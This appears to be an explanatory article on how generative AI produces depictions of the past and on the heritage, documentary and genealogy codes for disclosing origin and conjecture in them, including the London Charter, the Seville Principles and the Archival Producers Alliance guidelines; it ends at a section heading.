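# Fidelity and disclosure standards for AI-generated depictions of the past

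## What a generated picture of the past is, and what a viewer needs to know about it

A generated depiction of the past is a still image or video of a past person, place or event, made wholly or partly by a generative AI model. Archaeologists and artists have long made reconstructions, which are pictures or models of something lost, inferred from surviving evidence. The eighteenth-century antiquary William Stukeley used his fieldwork to draw Stonehenge and Avebury as they might once have stood. *Reconstruction Art and Disciplinary Practice* (Perry and Johnson, 2014) examines the career of Alan Sorrell, who made reconstructions for Britain's Ministry of Works and other bodies between the 1930s and the 1970s. Generated depictions and reconstructions all contain conjecture, which is any part of a depiction that the surviving evidence does not settle. *Concerning the Paradox of Paradata* (Beacham,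 2011) describes written history, too, as a sometimes unstable mixture of fact and conjecture.

Image generators let people make pictures of the past quickly and without knowing anything about the period. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, on every subject, and that its quickest model can make an image in about six seconds. A viewer may want to know whether AI made the picture, which parts of it are guesses, and whether it agrees with what historians and archaeologists have found. Because of how generators work, very little of this is visible in the image itself.

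### How a generator fills the frame

Developers train image generators on very large collections of pictures paired with text, much of it from the internet. In the most widely used family, diffusion models, training consists of spoiling pictures and learning to repair them. As Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, sets out, the training program takes a clean picture x₀ and mixes in random noise ε to get a spoiled version:

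x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the step t rises, so the picture at late steps is almost pure noise. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and the actual noise, ε.

To generate a picture, the program reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, with the user's prompt in place of the caption, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. Many systems compute the estimate twice at each step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Autoregressive generators instead build a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. Both methods stop only when every part of the frame has a value. An illustrator can leave a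 corner of the paper blank where something is unknown, but a generator has no value for "unknown", and any blank or blurred area it produces is generated like the rest of the picture.

The prompt specifies very little of this. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length leaves out most of what an image must contain, including where the light comes from, what a carpet's surface looks like and what the people are wearing. For its 2025 report on whether prompting makes someone an author, the U.S. Copyright Office asked a generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt did not mention the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression,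 the clothes under its robe, or the out-of-place human hand that appeared in the image.

These extra details come from patterns in the training pictures and from the random noise at the start. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a photo of flowers", for which the model has to supply colour, shape and background. The results are not spread evenly over the possibilities. Generators tend to supply men for professional roles, and "USA President" consistently produces Donald Trump. No photographs of the Roman world exist, so a model's patterns for Roman streets come from pictures of ruins and objects, and from later paintings, films and reconstructions. A model that favours the most common pattern in that material will not necessarily produce the one best supported by evidence.

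In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a second model to read the internal state of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at three points in its 28 steps, and to answer 3,000 questions about details absent from the prompts. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while answers about clothing, hair, texture and colour kept improving substantially. This evidence is indirect, since a detail may be present before the second model can read it, but it suggests that much of what a historian of dress would want to check takes shape after the composition.

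A generator also returns a picture when the prompt contains a word that its training never covered. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a user enters "pagpag", the Tagalog name for a dish of scavenged leftovers, Midjourney can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. The paper calls the stock pictures that recur across unrelated prompts "default images". This error is obvious, but the name of a rare Roman garment is more dangerous, because the generator could show an ordinary tunic instead and few viewers would notice.

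This process leaves no record of reasons. An illustrator who paints a wall red can point to red plaster from the trench, but a generator's red comes from its training and its starting noise, and a second run might give yellow. Even the tool that Yamamoto and colleagues built can show only that a wall is going to be red, not which find supports the colour, because the colour wasn't based on a find.

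OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about a request and searches the web before drawing. Such a system could well look up an excavation report, but it would still have to fill in whatever the report left open. The card lists an attached record in an industry format called C2PA and an invisible watermark, which both concern where the file came from and don't show which details in the image are based on a source.

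### Origin, conjecture and accuracy

When people ask whether a picture of the past is "real", they often mix up three questions: whether AI made or altered it (origin), which parts are guesses (conjecture), and whether it agrees with the evidence (accuracy). Fidelity is how closely the picture agrees with the evidence.

Origin is how a file was produced, and it doesn't establish how much of the picture is conjecture or whether the picture is accurate. Conjecture and accuracy are harder to keep apart. A detail counts as an error only if evidence contradicts it. Tomatoes on a Roman market stall are an anachronism because the plant reached Europe from the Americas in the sixteenth century. If no cloth has survived from the town, a blue tunic on the stallholder is a guess that nobody can check. A picture can therefore be free of errors and still consist mostly of guesses.

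Both kinds of detail usually appear in the same figure. *Reconstruction drawings*, by the excavators of the Ness of Brodgar, a prehistoric site in Orkney, explains that the people there certainly had leather, beadwork, feathers and at least four colours of pigment, and that they coloured their walls and themselves. Any idea of what those people looked like is little better than a guess, but a drawing of one of them still has to include a face.

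### One Roman street, three pictures

Suppose excavators uncover a street in a Roman town in Britain. They find the road surface, the stone footings of a row of shops, roof tiles and scraps of red wall plaster. Nothing survives of the upper walls, the shopfronts, the goods or the people.

An artist paints the street in watercolour with the excavators' help. Hodgson (2001), in *Archaeological reconstruction*, a guide for illustrators, explains how much of such a picture the artist chooses, including the hour, the season, the height of the viewpoint, and an angle that can hide unknown areas in the background. He also shows a Roman townscape by Casper Johnson whose free yet detailed handling, in his view, gives an impression of the balance between fact and conjecture. Nobody takes the watercolour for anything but a painting, so its origin is clear. It does moderately well at showing conjecture,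 because viewers can tell from the loose brushwork that some of the street is guesswork, though not that the footings are certain and the shutters invented. It may still be inaccurate. Artists make mistakes too, and memorable ones last. Hodgson blames generations of comic annuals for the Viking's winged helmet.

Suppose an archaeologist makes the picture with a generator instead. She supplies the site plan, specifies the tiles and the plaster, and rejects twenty versions in which the road is too wide or the roofs are wrong. The final image may agree with every find from the trench, perhaps better than the watercolour does, but the upper storey, for which there is no evidence, looks as solid as the footings. If she posts the image without a notice, it fails on origin. It also fails on conjecture unless she records which details she specified and which the generator added, and a year later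 she may not remember whether she asked for the shutters.

Someone else types "a busy street in Roman Britain, photorealistic" and posts the first result on a platform that labels it "AI-generated". The label fully discloses the image's origin. As for conjecture, the only thing to disclose is that the whole image is guesswork about this street, including any part that happens to be right. The image may or may not be accurate, and auditors have begun to measure how often such images are inaccurate.

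An "AI-generated" label would be equally accurate on the image made from a one-line prompt and on the archaeologist's. Viewers therefore can't use it to distinguish the two, though they differ in almost everything a historian would care about.

### Labels and the records behind them

An origin label is a notice to viewers that AI made or altered the content, such as a caption reading "made with AI". An uncertainty label is a notice or visual mark that shows which parts have evidence behind them and which are conjecture. For example, a drawing by a person or an AI might use solid lines for surviving walls and dotted lines for conjectured ones.

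Labels depend on records, and the terms for these records are easy to confuse. Metadata are data about a file or object, such as its title, maker, date and format. Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards, for instance that a particular generator produced it on a particular day and someone later cropped it. Paradata are the record of the reasoning and choices behind a reconstruction, for instance that a wall is red because of the plaster and that the shutters are invented. In *Towards Transparency in Visualisation Based Research*, Drew Baker of King's College London argued for recording paradata as a stream of information parallel to metadata.

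The London Charter, a set of principles for computer-made pictures and models of heritage, defines paradata in its *Glossary* as information about "human processes of understanding and interpretation". The word "human" matters for generated images because software can record provenance automatically when it saves a file, but paradata exist only if whoever made the picture weighed some evidence and noted what they did with it. Nobody weighed evidence for the Roman street generated from a one-line prompt, so it would have no paradata even if its provenance record were complete.

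In practice, even the simpler notices are inconsistent. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) shows what several platforms produced from the same request, a banana on a black background, and the visible watermarks and other origin signals differ from one platform to the next. *Hölder Dither* (2026), a paper on rendering shades of grey with patterns of marks, gives a fuller notice. It reproduces several old photographs and artworks that AI had sharpened and partly rebuilt, discloses the use of AI, and warns that the process may have added, removed or altered individual strokes. This notice covers conjecture as well as origin, but it applies to each image as a whole, so a reader still cannot tell an original stroke from a new one.

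### Why a photographic look matters

Unlike a watercolour, a photograph implies that somebody was there with a camera, and an image that looks like a photograph carries the same implication. Most viewers can correct for this when the image shows ancient Rome, because they know that cameras came much later, but that knowledge doesn't help them with the twentieth century. When OpenAI launched Images 2.0, one of its demonstrations imitated a photobook of spontaneous street shots from 1970s New York in the style of 35mm film. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reproduces the demonstration. Many real photographs like these exist, and an invented one could be mistaken for one of them.

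*Synthetic History* (2025), a study of how image generators depict different periods, found that models apply a visual style based on the date even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. A seventeenth-century scene comes out as a painting, and one from the 1910s as a monochrome photograph. Generated images of the recent past can therefore look like documentary evidence by default.

A photographic finish also makes every detail equally sharp, so it cannot hint at doubt as the loose brushwork in Johnson's townscape could. Hutchinson and colleagues question whether photographic realism should be the usual goal, and they propose that generators sometimes produce deliberately ambiguous images when the description leaves a point open. Careful illustrators who depict the past already do something close to this by hand.

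### What different kinds of evidence can settle

The evidence on how people should make and mark generated depictions comes from several fields, and none covers all three questions. Archaeologists and museum professionals have written standards for marking conjecture. These standards are good evidence of what specialists agreed to ask of one another, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone complies or whether visitors understand the marks.

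Accuracy is easiest to test where a right answer exists. In facial approximation, the estimation of a face from a skull, forensic researchers can compare the result with photographs of the person in life. These tests measure how accurate a skilled method can be, but only for faces, and they cannot be repeated on a Roman shopkeeper whose face nobody recorded. Audits of image generators cover many more subjects, but auditors also need something to check against. They can catch a known anachronism, such as tomatoes in a Roman scene, but miss invented details, such as shutters, that no evidence confirms or rules out. The audits' error rates also describe particular models, which developers may since have replaced.

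Experiments on viewers test whether a label or a photographic style changes what people believe. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference to the label, but it does not recreate the conditions in which someone scrolls past a picture on a phone. Cases from social media, and from museums, film-makers and governments that have used generated scenes, do come from ordinary viewing. They can show that a certain kind of confusion or complaint occurs, but not how often, because the images that fooled everyone are missing from the sample. Technical specifications and statutes set out what record a file should carry and what a publisher must disclose, but only tests and enforcement can show whether the record survives a screenshot or a regulator ever acts.

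## Written standards for marking conjecture

Conservators, archaeologists, film researchers and genealogists have written codes on how to show the public which parts of a building or picture are original and which are guesswork. Specialists based these codes on discussion and compromise rather than experiments, so each code is evidence of what its drafters considered good practice. Its weight depends on who took part and whether anyone outside the group later accepted it.

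### The Venice Charter

The oldest of these codes, the Venice Charter, deals with real buildings and was drafted at a congress on restoration in Venice in May 1964. Article 9 requires restorers to respect original material and authentic documents, and to "stop at the point where conjecture begins". Any further work that is indispensable must be distinct from the architectural composition.

ICOMOS, the International Council on Monuments and Sites, adopted the Venice Charter as its founding document in 1965, and forty years later the Charter became part of the guidelines for World Heritage sites. *Observations on Concepts in the Venice Charter*, which recounts this history, also argues that the English version of the preface fails to convey the original concepts. Conservators who cite the Charter in different languages may therefore have agreed to slightly different things.

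People who make pictures of the past cannot follow Article 9's ban on conjecture. A mason who doesn't know what a cornice looked like can stop and leave the column broken, but a pictorial reconstruction exists to show what is gone. Later codes for pictures drop the ban but still require that people be able to tell additions from originals.

### The London Charter

By the 1990s archaeologists and classicists were making computer models of lost buildings, and some of them worried that the models looked more certain than the evidence allowed. In February 2006, as Beacham recounts, 50 delegates met in London for two days to discuss how to make the reasoning behind such models visible. On the third day a smaller group of experts wrote the first draft of the London Charter. Its Advisory Board met in Brighton in November 2007 and extended the charter's aims to cover films and other entertainment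 that reconstruct heritage, after vigorous debate according to *A New Introduction to the London Charter* (Denard 2012). Version 2.1 followed in February 2009 and is still the version on the charter's website.

Denard, who headed the Charter's secretariat, describes most of its principles as deliberately conservative, consolidating what specialists already accepted. Italy's Ministry of Culture and EPOCH, a European network of about 90 research and cultural institutions, both adopted the Charter as an official guideline. Much of the evidence for the Charter's standing comes from people who helped write it, but the ministry's adoption is a matter of record.

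The London Charter lists six principles in *The Principles*. Principle 1 applies the Charter wherever people use computer-based visualisation to research heritage or present it to the public. Under this principle, each profession should write its own detailed guidelines, and each project should have a plan for following them. A museum that generates a Roman street for a gallery panel falls within this scope, although the 2009 text was not written with such tools in mind. The Charter's *Preamble* excludes contemporary art, fashion and design.

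Principle 2, on aims and methods, limits computer-based visualisation to cases where it is the most appropriate method. The choice between a photorealistic, an impressionistic and a schematic picture should depend on which is likely to serve the project's aim best. Denard explains that the drafters wanted to challenge the assumption that more lifelike graphics are always better, because they thought the pursuit of realism might be leading away from accountable knowledge. Under this principle, a museum should be able to explain why it used a generator rather than, for example, a line drawing. Speed might be an acceptable reason for a social media post but a poor one for a permanent display.

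Principle 3, on research sources, requires makers to identify and evaluate their sources in a structured, documented way. They should pay particular attention to how ideology, religion or taste may have shaped the visual sources. A nineteenth-century painting of a Roman market is partly evidence about the nineteenth century. People who use a generator can't check its training pictures this way because they don't know which ones influenced the result.

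Principle 4 of the London Charter, on documentation, bears most directly on conjecture. Denard argues for it by contrasting writing with pictures. A reader can follow a written argument step by step and look up its footnotes, but a picture presents its conclusion all at once without showing how the maker reached it, so scholars can't criticise the reasoning. The principle addresses this with a set of clauses, three of which matter most for pictures.

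Under clause 4.4, makers should tell users what the visualisation represents (for example, the site as it stands, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction) and "the extent and nature of any factual uncertainty". For the Roman street in Britain, makers might explain in a caption that the road and footings come from excavation and that everything above knee height is conjecture.

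Under clause 4.6, which covers paradata, makers should publish their decisions, including creative ones, so that others can see how the sources, the maker's background knowledge and the reasoning led to the result. For the street, an entry might explain that the illustrator copied the shutters from a better-preserved town. Clause 4.5 adds a complete list of sources, which would name that town.

Clause 4.10 deals with guesses that depend on other guesses. For example, an illustrator might estimate the height of an upper storey from the width of the footings, then size the windows to fit that height. If the estimate is wrong, the windows will be the wrong size too. Users should be able to see such dependencies and understand the reasoning behind them.

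Principles 5 and 6 of the Charter concern keeping the results and their documentation usable over the long term and making them as widely beneficial as possible. The Charter contains no scale for ranking certainty and no approved set of colours. Denard calls it a structured set of prompts rather than a checklist, and leaves grading methods to each project. Archaeologists have since developed such methods in some detail.

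### The Seville Principles

Archaeologists took up the invitation to write their own guidelines. According to the abstract of *Hacia una Carta Internacional de Arqueología Virtual*, the Spanish Society of Virtual Archaeology decided to lead the work after a 2009 conference. Denard and the archaeologist Donald Sanders liaised with the London Charter's board. The new code, the Seville Principles, adopted all the London Charter's objectives and added others, including criteria for measuring a project's quality, according to the Virtual World Heritage Laboratory's *Objectives of the Seville Principles*. ICOMOS ratified the principles in 2017, giving them formal backing from the heritage profession that few codes for pictures have.

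The draft wording of the eight principles in *The Principles of the Seville Charter* (Lopez-Menchero and Grande, 2018) is more concrete than the London Charter. The principle of authenticity requires that people can always distinguish what is real from what is not. Virtual restorations must show the different levels of accuracy on which they rest, either in the picture itself or in additional material. Under the draft, viewers should be able to tell apart remains still in their original place, remains that conservators have put back, parts rebuilt on top of original remains, and parts that exist only in the computer model.

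The same principle commits archaeologists to showing alternative interpretations when these are equally valid scientifically. If one hypothesis is stronger, they should endorse only that one. An image generator can easily produce a hundred versions of a street, but they would differ because of their starting noise. Two versions with different shutters represent two hypotheses only if an archaeologist has a reason for each.

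Following the principle of historical rigour can add conjecture. Under this principle, archaeologists shouldn't present an idyllic past of new-looking buildings and people who look like models. They should show decay as well as splendour, and people of different sizes and weights. Systematically showing lifeless cities is, in the draft's terms, "an historical falsehood". This is sensible advice, since Roman streets had people in them. But excavators rarely know what those people looked like, so each added figure is more conjecture to mark, and an empty street would be easier to label, though less true to Roman life.

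Scientific transparency means that other researchers must be able to test the work. A project should document its objectives, methods, reasoning and sources, along with its results. Under the draft, teams must also include archaeologists, preferably those who directed the excavation, and visitor studies should evaluate work intended for the public. Quality depends on rigour, "not the spectacularity" of the result.

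### Codes written for generative AI

The professions that work with photographs and film reacted quickly to AI generators, because a generated picture can pass for the real material they use. In 2023, documentary researchers in the United States noticed colleagues using generators to make what looked like archive photographs. They formed the Archival Producers Alliance, and more than 100 professionals signed its open letter. From January to March 2024, 17 members met weekly to write guidelines. They read the rules of broadcasters and unions, consulted two AI specialists and presented a draft at a documentary conference in April. Tracy (2024), in *Archival Producers Alliance unveils guidelines for ethical use of GenAI*, reported the final version in September.

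The Archival Producers Alliance's guidelines, available in French as *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation de l'IA générative dans les documentaires*, separate transparency within the production from transparency towards the audience. Within the production, the team adds a temporary watermark to generated material so that nobody mistakes it for archive footage during editing. The team also keeps a cue sheet, like the one kept for music, that lists each generated item's prompts, software version and terms, creation date, any reference material and its copyright status, and where the item appears in the film.

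The guidelines suggest alerting the audience with on-screen text, a distinctive frame around generated shots or an acknowledgement by the narrator. A notice at the start or end of the film should not be the only one, because people share clips separately. The Alliance also encourages film-makers to keep a source in its original form or tell viewers that they have changed it. Animating a photograph may falsely imply that the event was filmed. Extending its edges may add people or buildings that the photographer never saw.

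In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the Alliance's directors place generated scenes on a continuum with traditional re-enactments. They consider generated scenes riskier because they take so little time and money to make, and because a scene presented as real in one film can end up in others.

This code can also spread through insurance. *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2025) describes how an earlier guide to the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying gave insurers the confidence to cover documentaries that relied on that rule, known as fair use. The Alliance hopes this code will have the same effect. Producers need the information on a cue sheet when they apply for insurance against legal claims, so even a film-maker who doesn't care about historical accuracy has a reason to keep one. The Alliance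 supplies a template, the *APA GenAI Tracker / Cue Sheet*.

Genealogists faced a different problem because many of them were using generators to repair family photographs. Myers's *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records* reproduces a portrait of Margaret Thompson from about 1885. Around 2020 someone edited the picture in Photoshop, converting it to black and white, adjusting the contrast and removing spots. In September 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image performed the same three tasks, but it also altered Thompson's face and the neckline of her dress, and left out her brooch.

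The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026) includes a November 2025 position statement by sixteen coalition members on modifying and generating historical images with AI. Under the statement, anyone who does this should add a visible label, cite the original source, and treat the result as an illustration, never as proof of identity, time or place. The National Genealogical Society adopted the coalition's *Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in Genealogy* (2025) in full, and other professional bodies endorsed them, but the endorsements do not extend to the statement on images.

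Recent guidance for archives and libraries deals mainly with collections and files. The Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* explains how to prepare and document records before AI systems process them. The University of Virginia Library's *Statement of Shared Practice and UVA Archival AI Protocol* helps archives negotiate with companies that want to train AI on their holdings. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, call on libraries, archives and museums to adopt provenance technology. These documents may improve the material that generators learn from and what viewers can find out about a file. Marking a conjectural roof in a reconstruction is a separate task, and museums can find rules for it in the London and Seville texts.

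Polmanarkivet, a small, self-funded archive of one family's history over six centuries, has one of the stricter written policies on images. It uses AI to translate letters and draft articles, but it doesn't generate or alter images and present them as historical evidence. It also doesn't colourise or reconstruct the originals it holds, because it considers an original's condition part of the record.

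### Where the codes differ

The table covers the codes that set rules for pictures or restorations.

| Code | Origin label | Uncertainty label | Sources named | Prompts kept | Original preserved | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice Charter, Article 9 | Additions must be distinct | Work stops where conjecture begins | Work must respect authentic documents | Not applicable | Yes | Not covered in this article |
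| The London Charter, version 2.1 | No specific label, but makers describe unfamiliar methods | Yes, extent and nature | Complete list | Not mentioned; decisions published | Not covered | Nobody named; others can evaluate |
| Seville Principles, draft in Lopez-Menchero and Grande | Virtual parts distinguished from remains | Yes, levels of accuracy | Yes | Not mentioned; techniques and reasoning documented | Virtual work should not replace real restoration | Mixed team including archaeologists; other researchers |
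| Archival Producers Alliance | Yes, in several places | No | Reference material, in internal log | Yes | Original form kept, or viewers told | Lawyers |
| Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy, statement on images | Yes, visible on every image | No grading; whole image is illustration only | Original cited | Encouraged as part of a fuller citation | Users can still find it | Nobody named |
| Polmanarkivet | Disclosure on articles; no generated images as evidence | Doubtful translations flagged | Yes | AI chats kept | Yes, unaltered | The person who publishes |

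The heritage codes call for makers to show uncertainty but barely address which software they used. The film and genealogy codes call for a notice that AI was involved but not for a rating of how certain each part of a picture is. Each group addressed the mistake its own audience was likely to make. In 2009, viewers were unlikely to mistake a computer model of a temple for a photograph, so its makers focused on showing that parts such as the roof were conjectural. A documentary audience may well mistake a generated photograph for a real one, so producers focus first on preventing that. A photorealistic generated street raises both problems, and a museum that followed any single row would leave one of them unaddressed.

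### Objections to the codes

Beacham, one of the London Charter's chairs, wrote about a possible paradox in paradata. He cites the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who admitted that he could never determine the exact truth about any historical fact and had to accept an account full of conjecture. If every fact is mixed with conjecture, a record that neatly separates the two implies more certainty than historians have. A gap in the evidence also doesn't mean that nothing was there, so reconstruction requires someone to imagine what was, but requiring documentation encourages people to stay within the evidence.

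Beacham's answer is to allow conjecture with safeguards, such as qualifications and an indication of where fact ends. He finds a precedent in Herodotus, who gave several incompatible versions of a story and told readers when he disbelieved one. This works if the record allows degrees of confidence. Archaeologists might one day reinterpret the footings of the Roman shops, but the evidence for them will remain far stronger than the evidence for the shutters. The argument is weaker if the record has only two categories, which is one reason archaeologists went on to build graded scales.

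Poor uptake is a more damaging objection. *Preserving Authenticity in Virtual Heritage* examined 264 papers published between 2012 and 2017 from five series of digital heritage conferences. Although specialists wrote these papers for other specialists, only nine contained 3D models that a reader could open. Another 19 gave web links to models, but none of the links worked by 1 September 2018. The survey measured access to models rather than compliance with a charter, but the Seville Principles require that other researchers be able to test a model, and they can hardly do that if they can't open it.

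In *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles*, Frischer and Bendicho (2025) propose an oversight committee, a voluntary register of projects and peer review through a journal, with a seal for projects that comply. Bendicho led the drafting of the principles, so the proposal amounts to an admission that ratification alone did not put them into practice. A seal could help visitors recognise careful work, but it would do nothing about careless work, because registration is voluntary and the makers of such work have no reason to apply.

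Cost is a serious obstacle for small museums. *Artificial Intelligence and Archaeological Illustration* points out that human illustrators are expensive and that digital modelling needs software, equipment and training, so pictures of the past have mostly come from large projects and institutions. Kansa (2026), in *Archaeology in the AI Era*, describes digital libraries, museum collections and repositories as typically running on "shoe-string budgets". An AI generator removes most of the cost of making a picture but doesn't reduce the cost of writing the paradata. A day spent writing down the reasons was a small addition to an illustration that took three weeks, but it is nearly all of the work when the picture takes six seconds.

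The codes differ greatly in how much work they take to follow. A genealogist can add a label and a one-line citation in a minute. Polmanarkivet's main rule on historical images takes no work, since it is not to alter them. The London Charter calls for a complete list of sources and published reasoning, which is far more work, though Denard argues from experience that using the Charter as a set of prompts when planning a project saves significant time. However, Denard promoted the Charter, and the claim concerns funded modelling projects, which are very different from a volunteer making a poster. A small museum might reasonably begin with an honest caption about what is known and document individual details only where it has evidence to cite. Kansa also cautions about relying on cheap AI services, because investors currently subsidise them and prices may rise.

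The last objection is aesthetic. Notices and colour codes can spoil the feeling of looking into the past, which is often why a museum commissioned the picture. However, the London Charter allows documentation in any effective medium, and the Seville draft allows levels of accuracy to appear in additional material, so a museum can hang a clean picture beside a marked one. Denard suggests that integrity gives an encounter with the past an additional "frisson", though he offers no evidence for it. People can still copy the clean picture without the marked one, a problem the documentary producers recognised when they warned about clips.

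### Choices that nobody made

These replies all depend on someone knowing why the picture looks as it does. Clause 4.6 is about decisions, but a generated image may contain thousands of details that nobody decided on, from the grain of the wood to the expression on a passer-by's face. The person who typed the prompt may not have noticed most of them.

The same gap appears in generated narration. In a Nieman Lab article, Stephanie Jenkins, a co-founder of the Archival Producers Alliance, observes that the narration's emphasis and emotion are "algorithmically decided". A producer can document the script and the name of the software, but cannot explain why the voice falters on a particular word.

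*GenAI-Based Reconstruction of Prehistoric Remains* (Barceló and Tzerpou, 2025) shows how far careful instructions can reduce the problem at La Draga, an Early Neolithic lakeside settlement in north-eastern Spain where wet ground has preserved timber. Archaeologists had already built physical replicas of its houses, which later excavations contradicted. They had also briefed an illustrator to depict the houses, and made a 3D computer model by extending the surviving pieces according to geometry and building practice.

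Barceló and Tzerpou gave the image generators a long, detailed prompt. It described a timber platform 6.27 metres long and 3.5 metres wide, on poles 20 to 80 centimetres high, with a hut three metres square on top. The A-shaped roof, angled at 58 degrees and covered in grass and mud, came down to the ground, so the hut had no side walls, only front and back walls of wattle and daub. ArchGPT, a version of ChatGPT specialised for architecture, produced a picture broadly similar to those from Grok 3 and Gemini. Stable Diffusion and the generator used by Perplexity produced completely different pictures from the same prompt, which Barceló and Tzerpou class as "hallucinations".

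Even this prompt left important matters open. It gives the roof angle as 58 degrees without specifying which angle. On a hut three metres wide, the ridge would be about 2.4 metres up if the roof slopes at 58 degrees, but about 2.7 metres up if the angle at the top of the A is 58 degrees. Someone building a 3D model has to choose between these before the roof will fit. An image generator can draw a roof without choosing, and Barceló and Tzerpou note that nobody can recover precise measurements from the resulting flat picture.

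The archaeologists also asked AI systems to check the pictures. ChatGPT approved an ArchGPT image without giving details. Perplexity listed specific faults in a Gemini image, including tall stilts, visible side walls and a deck with railings that the prompt never mentioned, and compared the design to a tropical resort. Part of its assessment was wrong because it relied on a 2008 publication that later research had overturned. When asked to compare three pictures, it rated Grok's as more precise than the one from the archaeologists' own model.

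Barceló and Tzerpou draw a distinction between consistency and validation that any reviewer of a generated depiction could use. Checking consistency means asking whether the picture matches the instructions, for example whether the roof has grass on it. Validation means asking whether it matches the past. Software can do a fair amount of the consistency check. Validation depends on incomplete evidence, which AI systems may lack or may have only in an outdated version. A picture can pass the consistency check and still be wrong because the prompt was wrong.

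Their framework treats the prompt as a set of constraints. Nouns fix which objects appear, adjectives fix their properties, and negative instructions such as "no metal tools" exclude anachronisms. To find out how much the prompt really fixed, they propose generating more than 100 versions, sorting them by features such as roof type, and calculating the Shannon entropy of each feature:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

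The entropy of a detail across a set of pictures is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pictures showing option i. If half the pictures have thatched roofs, a quarter turf and a quarter bark, H is 1.5 bits. If every picture has wattle-and-daub walls, H is zero. A high value means the prompt left that detail open. The values are then compared with those from a looser prompt such as "Neolithic house".

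Barceló and Tzerpou propose this method but do not report results from it. They call for the same prompt and seed (the number that sets the starting noise) throughout, but in practice the seed would have to change, because a fixed seed normally returns much the same picture. A low value could mean that the prompt fixed the feature or that the model always draws it that way, as with the default images that Simonen and colleagues described. The comparison with the looser prompt helps to separate these causes. If a model produces thatch every time for both prompts, the thatch probably came from the model. The method would at least let a maker record that the roofing varied between runs and that the one on display is an arbitrary pick.

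Barceló and Tzerpou also argue that generators are held to a double standard, since human experts bring unconscious biases to their reconstructions and often leave little record of how they interpreted the evidence. A study by Diane Gifford-Gonzalez, cited in the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, offers good evidence of such bias. None of the 231 depictions of prehistoric men it examined showed a man touching a child, a woman or an older person. The illustrators probably absorbed this convention and repeated it without deciding to, much as a model does with conventions in its training pictures.

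Image generators have habits, as illustrators do, but they cannot be questioned in the same way. An archaeologist can ask an illustrator why a man in the scene stands apart, and the illustrator can give a reason, admit to having none, or redraw him with a child on his shoulders. A chatbot will also give a reason if asked, but when an image generator drew the picture, the chatbot writes that explanation afterwards, and it may not describe how the picture was made.

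### What could go in the record instead

Prompt logs are the simplest remedy, and the documentary producers' cue sheet is the most developed example. A log records what the maker asked for, so a viewer can see that the red wall was an instruction and the shutters were not, but it doesn't record the reasons. The La Draga prompt, for example, gives an angle of 58 degrees, and the grounds for that number are in the archaeologists' earlier work on the building. Someone has to attach a source to each line before the log becomes paradata. The cue sheet's recommended contents also omit the seed and the rejected versions. If an archaeologist discards twenty streets because the road is too wide, those twenty informed judgements are lost unless she notes them.

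A maker can constrain the generator further by supplying reference images, such as a photograph of the excavated plaster or a plan of the street. Supplying a source can even let a person make a choice that the generator would otherwise make. In *On Top*, a documentary Squire describes, the subject, Jaime, recorded old diary entries as a voice-over, and a voice tool then recreated how Jaime had sounded before transitioning. The tool took the inflections from the new recording, so the emphasis, which Jenkins worries about, came from Jaime. But the generator may depart from a reference. Gemini was given the whole portrait of Margaret Thompson and still left out the brooch. Someone therefore needs to compare the logged reference images with the output, detail by detail, which few people will do.

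Expert sign-off puts a person's judgement at the end of the process. The Seville draft already asks for the excavators to take part, and *HARF*, by Arzomand, Kalganova and Rustell, builds expert validation into a procedure for reconstructing the Buddhas of Bamiyan, the Afghan statues that the Taliban destroyed in 2001. An expert can catch the wide road and the medieval roof, but she can report at most that nothing contradicts the shutters. If the record reads only "approved by the site director", viewers may take that as support for every detail, including those the director couldn't judge or never looked at. A useful sign-off would list what the expert checked and describe the rest as supplied by the software and unexamined.

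Some makers prefer to do without a generator. *Modeling Memory* (2025) argues that 3D reconstructions led by archaeologists remain vital because their methods are open to inspection and AI-generated models miss the nuances of archaeological reasoning. For the La Draga model, for example, the team began with the measured remains and added poles, boards, platform, rafters, ridge beams and roof covering in stages, so a critic can accept the model up to the stage they disagree with. This approach takes time and skill, which is why small museums turned to generators. Modelling by hand does not guarantee a complete record either. A modeller who applies a stock wood texture or adds a ready-made tree beside the house has also accepted a detail without a reason, and a measured post and an invented rafter can look equally solid in the finished model unless someone marks the difference.

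## Grading and drawing uncertainty in a reconstruction

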